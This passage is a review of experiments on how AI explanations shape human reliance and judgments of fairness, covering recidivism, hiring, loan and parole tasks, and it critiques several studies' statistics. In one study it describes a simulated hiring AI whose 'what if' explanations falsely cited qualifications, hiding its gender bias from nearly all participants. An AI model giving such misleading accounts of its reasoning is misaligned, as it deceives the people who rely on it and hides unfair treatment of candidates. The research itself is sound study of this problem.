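| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made participants agree more often with the chatbot, whether its answer was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones, although they clicked on the sources only about a quarter of the time. Because half the answers were wrong, average accuracy works out to 44.5% with the answer alone, 47.7% with an explanation and 52.6% with sources. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, which helps explain why participants agreed so often with the chatbot's errors.

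People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. In one answer, the AI stated that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, so readers could find the error by comparing the two numbers. Only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained such contradictions, and Kim and colleagues did not vary them experimentally, so the questions may account for part of the difference. Still, the result suggests that an explanation can reduce overreliance if it gives people something they can check.

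In her later writing, Liao also treats the value of an explanation as depending on the reader and the task. In *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, Liao and Varshney (2022) argue that studies with real users can reveal pitfalls in existing methods, and that overcoming these pitfalls requires improving the design and questioning the methods' assumptions. They recommend finding out what users want to know before choosing an explanation.

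Liao and others compiled a list of more than 50 questions about AI by interviewing 20 designers about 16 AI applications. Feature contributions explain why a model made a particular prediction, but the list puts questions about how well the AI performs in a separate category. A loan officer deciding whether to overrule a prediction may be curious about the reasons for it, but mainly needs to know how likely it is to be wrong.

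## How explanations changed judgments of fairness

Explanations may help people notice an unfair prediction even when they do not help them notice a wrong one. In the study by Dodge and colleagues, people gave lower fairness ratings to the more biased of two models, and to cases in which the defendant's race had changed the prediction. Local explanations seemed to make people more sensitive to those cases than global ones did, though the evidence is weaker. Later experiments suggest that people who notice unfairness do not always make fairer decisions.

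Perceived fairness is how fair people say a system is. Researchers calculate measured fairness from a system's predictions or decisions, for example by comparing how often a lender accepts applications from men and from women. An explanation can change either one without changing the other.

### Two models of reoffending

The data came from Broward County, Florida, and from COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had reported that COMPAS often overestimated the risk for African American defendants. Dodge and colleagues trained their own model instead of testing COMPAS. They used logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each attribute and converts the total into a probability. The five attributes were race, age, the seriousness of the charge, the number of prior convictions and whether the person had juvenile convictions.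 For simplicity, the researchers kept only defendants recorded as Caucasian or African American.

The original model added 0.177 to the log-odds of reoffending if the defendant was African American, which would raise a 50% risk to 54%. The researchers then adjusted the training data to weaken the influence of race, using a method that penalises large changes to any record. The retrained model instead subtracted 0.036, which would lower a 50% risk to 49%. Accuracy barely changed, from 67.1% to 67.6%.

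In September 2018, 160 Mechanical Turk workers each judged the cases of six defendants, two of which were race-dependent. Each worker saw predictions from one of the two models, with one of four styles of explanation, so about 20 people saw each of the eight combinations. For each case, workers read about the defendant, made their own prediction, saw the software's prediction and its explanation, then rated its fairness and gave their reasons. Nobody saw predictions without explanations, so the study's comparison of the four styles cannot show whether any of them is better than no explanation.

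### Four explanations for one defendant

Leon, an invented defendant, is an African American man in his thirties with a few prior convictions. The original model predicts that he will reoffend, but it would predict the opposite if he were Caucasian.

| Style | Type | What a participant would see |
|---|---|---|
| Feature influence | Global | Plus and minus signs for every category in the model, such as "+" for African American and "0" for Caucasian, with asterisks beside Leon's |
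| Demographic | Global | The share of people in each category who reoffended, such as 55% of African American and 40% of Caucasian defendants |
| Sensitivity | Local | A statement that if Leon had been Caucasian, the software would have predicted that he was not likely to reoffend |
| Case-based | Local | A statement that the training data contained 20 people identical to Leon, of whom 11 (55%) reoffended |

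The reoffending rates for the two racial groups come from an example in the paper, and Leon's other figures are invented.

Both global explanations show that race is connected with the prediction, but not that it decided Leon's case. A participant would have to add up Leon's plus and minus signs to find that out from the feature influence list, and the signs give the weights only roughly. The sensitivity explanation states in one sentence that race decided his case. The case-based explanation does not single out race, but it shows that people like Leon reoffended only slightly more often than not.

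### What people rated as unfair

Participants rated race-dependent cases as clearly less fair than other cases (F(1,152) = 103.25, p < .001). They also rated the original model's predictions as less fair than the processed model's (F(1,152) = 4.65, p = .03). In both comparisons, the predictions they rated lower were also less fair by the study's measures.

Ratings differed more between race-dependent and other cases with local explanations than with global ones, but the overall test of whether this gap varied by explanation style was only marginally significant (p = .07). The gap was larger with sensitivity explanations than with feature influence explanations (p = .02), and perhaps larger than with demographic explanations (p = .07). It may also have been larger with case-based explanations than with feature influence explanations (p = .07). Dodge and colleagues write that these results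 validate the advantage of local explanations, which is too strong because only one of the three comparisons falls below the usual threshold of .05.

Case-based explanations tended to receive the lowest fairness ratings, but the differences from feature influence (p = .06) and demographic explanations (p = .08) were only marginally significant. One participant objected that the software had compared a defendant with "only 22 other identical individuals". For 16% of the test data, the matching cases contradicted the prediction, because fewer than half of the identical people had the outcome that the model predicted.

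Global explanations had a more favourable effect on people who already approved of using machine learning in decisions. These people gave higher fairness ratings overall, and feature influence explanations raised their ratings more than case-based explanations did (p = .01). The difference between demographic and case-based explanations was in the same direction but weaker (p = .10).

These differences between styles are only in perceived fairness. The researchers used the same two models and drew on the same 24 defendants for every style, so a higher average rating for one style does not mean its predictions were fairer. A company that wanted its software to seem fair could choose a global explanation without changing the model.

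### The role of people's own views

Dodge and colleagues had also predicted that sensitivity explanations would expose race-dependent cases best when they described the original model, because that model gave race more weight. The first analysis found no sign of this three-way interaction between explanation style, model and type of case (p = .66).

The researchers then added to the analysis participants' views on using race to predict criminal risk, which a survey had measured on scales such as "unethical" to "ethical". About a third (33.1%) considered it fair or were neutral. With these views included, the predicted interaction became significant (p = .03) and appeared to depend on them (p = .05). Among participants who considered using race unfair, a sentence saying that another race would have changed the result lowered the fairness rating sharply. The others did not object to such sentences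 and did not rate the original model as less fair than the processed one.

This explanation is plausible, but the finding is exploratory. The researchers tried three personal characteristics in combination with the other factors and removed terms that were not significant, which makes a p-value of .03 more likely to arise by chance. The two tests also measure different things, because once the analysis allows the pattern to vary with people's views, the three-way test applies to people at one point on the scale of views rather than to the participants as a whole.

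The numbers were also small, since a third of the 160 participants is about 53 people, or about seven for each combination of model and explanation. Although the paper calls these views "prior positions", participants reported them after judging all six cases. Someone who had just read that race changed a prediction might have become more opposed to using race.

A later study gives some support to the broader idea that people judge an AI's fairness by their own standards. In *It's only fair when I think it's fair*, Zipperling, Deck and colleagues (2025) gave people AI recommendations on credit applications or on whether offenders would reoffend. They measured the gender bias of the AI and of each participant as the difference between the rates at which men and women received a favourable decision. The closer the two biases were, the fairer participants rated the AI and the less often they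 overrode it.

A participant who favours men could therefore see an even-handed AI as unfair and make unequal decisions despite its equal recommendations. The researchers varied the AI's bias but could not assign participants' own biases, so other differences between participants may explain part of the relationship. Global explanations made no significant difference to perceived fairness.

### Unfair or merely uncertain

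The low fairness ratings for race-dependent cases were the strongest result in the study by Dodge and colleagues, but participants may have rated these predictions as unfair because they were close to guesses, regardless of the role race played. Race added only 0.177 to the log-odds, so it could change a prediction only if the model's confidence was no higher than about 54%. In the race-dependent cases, confidence averaged 52% for the original model and 50% for the processed model.

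Participants saw no confidence scores, but they could sense the uncertainty in other ways. They had just made their own prediction and may have found it difficult. Case-based explanations also showed that similar people were split almost evenly. One participant who saw demographic percentages complained, "It could go either way."

The absence of a three-way interaction fits this account. If people were reacting mainly to the influence of race, sensitivity explanations should have produced a smaller difference in ratings with the processed model. But this is weak evidence, because even a very small weight can change a prediction when confidence is 50%, and the experiment may have been too small to detect such a reduction.

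A better comparison was possible. Suppose the original model predicts with 52% confidence that an African American defendant will *not* reoffend. This prediction is as uncertain as Leon's, but changing the defendant's race to Caucasian would only strengthen it. If people still rated Leon's prediction as less fair, uncertainty could not be the reason.

Some participants certainly objected to the use of race. One read that a Caucasian defendant would have received a different prediction if African American, and called it "racial profiling". This suggests why a local explanation could work here when feature bars did not help Zhang's participants judge single predictions. Participants here could read the flaw in a sentence, while Zhang's had to infer uncertainty from the bars, and most people already believe that race should not decide such a case. Neither experiment tested this interpretation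 directly, and the studies also differed in their tasks and measures.

### Whether noticing unfairness makes decisions fairer

Dodge's participants only rated the software. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) studied both ratings and decisions. They asked 600 people whether short biographies belonged to professors or teachers. Everyone received the same 14 AI recommendations. Six were wrong, all in ways that followed stereotypes, labelling women professors as teachers and men teachers as professors.

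One group saw job-related words highlighted, such as "faculty". Another saw highlighted words associated with gender, such as "husband", and a third saw no highlighting. People who saw gendered words gave the AI a lower fairness rating than people who saw job-related words did (2.54 compared with 3.53 on a five-point scale). They also overrode the AI more often, both when its recommendations were right and when they were wrong. Accuracy was between 57% and 59% in all three groups, with no significant difference.

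Highlighting gendered words nevertheless improved measured fairness. Without highlighting, people mistook 41.3% of women professors for teachers, compared with 21.9% of men professors. Highlighting gendered words halved this gap, from 19.3 points to 9.7, while highlighting job-related words widened it. The gap narrowed because people made fewer of these mistakes about women and more about men, but they got no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Three of the six women whom the AI called teachers were professors, so overriding one of these recommendations at random was as likely to create an error as to correct one.

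In a loan task with 350 participants, explanations made decisions less equal. For *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) trained models to disadvantage women. One kind used gender directly, and the other used the applicant's university, which indirectly disadvantaged women because some universities were women's colleges. The explanations were bar charts showing how much each feature contributed to the model's prediction.

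When the bar chart included gender, people were more likely to recognise that the model was unfair, but they approved fewer women than people who saw no explanation. When the bias came through the university, the chart did not help people notice it, and they again approved fewer women. Some participants treated the chart as evidence about the applicant and wrote, for example, that a woman's college was not a good one.

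Goyal and colleagues then told participants that the model was biased. In the university version, people who had explanations made more equal decisions after this warning. But across the study, people with both explanations and warnings did not make significantly more equal decisions than people with neither. One participant who received the warning reasoned that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

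The two studies may disagree because of what else their explanations contained, though neither team tested this. Schoeffer's gendered highlighting left out the job-related words, so the AI's answer seemed to have no good basis. Goyal's bars showed gender or university beside sensible considerations such as the size of the loan, which may have made a refusal easier to accept.

An explanation can also direct attention away from the bias. Kuhl and Bush (2025), in *When Bias Backfires*, had 294 people choose between pairs of job candidates. In pairs with a man and a woman, the simulated AI always recommended the man to some participants and the woman to others, whatever the candidates' qualifications. Its explanations had the same "what if" form as Dodge's sensitivity style, but they named qualifications. A typical explanation was that the AI would have recommended the other candidate if her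 education score had been higher. This was untrue, because only gender mattered in those pairs.

Only 8 of the 294 participants detected the AI's gender bias. When participants later made choices without the AI, those who had seen no explanations favoured the same gender as the AI had, while those who had seen explanations favoured the other gender. Since so few people detected the bias, the reversal seems unlikely to have been a deliberate correction.

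A more direct approach is to show people how biased the AI is. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested this with 48 people making parole decisions. Each person decided some cases alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. The AI and the charts were simulated. The researchers calculated the absolute difference between each participant's parole denial rates for African American and Caucasian candidates. The average difference was smallest with the chart, and the researchers concluded that such explanations make decisions fairer.

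The number of decisions could explain this more simply. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart, and chance differences shrink as the number of decisions grows. The last column of the table shows the average difference for someone who tosses a fair coin for every candidate and so has no bias. With n candidates from each group, it is C(2n, n) / 4ⁿ, where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n.

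| Condition | Decisions | Reported difference by race | Difference from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27.1 points | 27.3 points |
| With AI | 16 | 18.8 points | 19.6 points |
| With AI and bias chart | 32 | 14.4 points | 14.0 points |

Participants were right about 60% of the time, which is better than guessing, but chance alone could produce almost exactly the reported improvement. Daish and colleagues state that a simulation run before the study found no significant effect of the unequal numbers of decisions, which is hard to reconcile with this calculation. Giving every condition the same number would have avoided the problem.

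People may also avoid explanations that could reveal unfairness. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, had participants act as lenders with an AI that predicted the risk of default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised borrowers who were women or not White, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations.

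In one condition that drew attention to fairness audits, participants whose pay favoured the lender were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip explanations than those whose pay did not, according to a summary by Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute. The difference almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced demographic ones, which suggests that people were avoiding what they might learn about discrimination rather than extra information in general.
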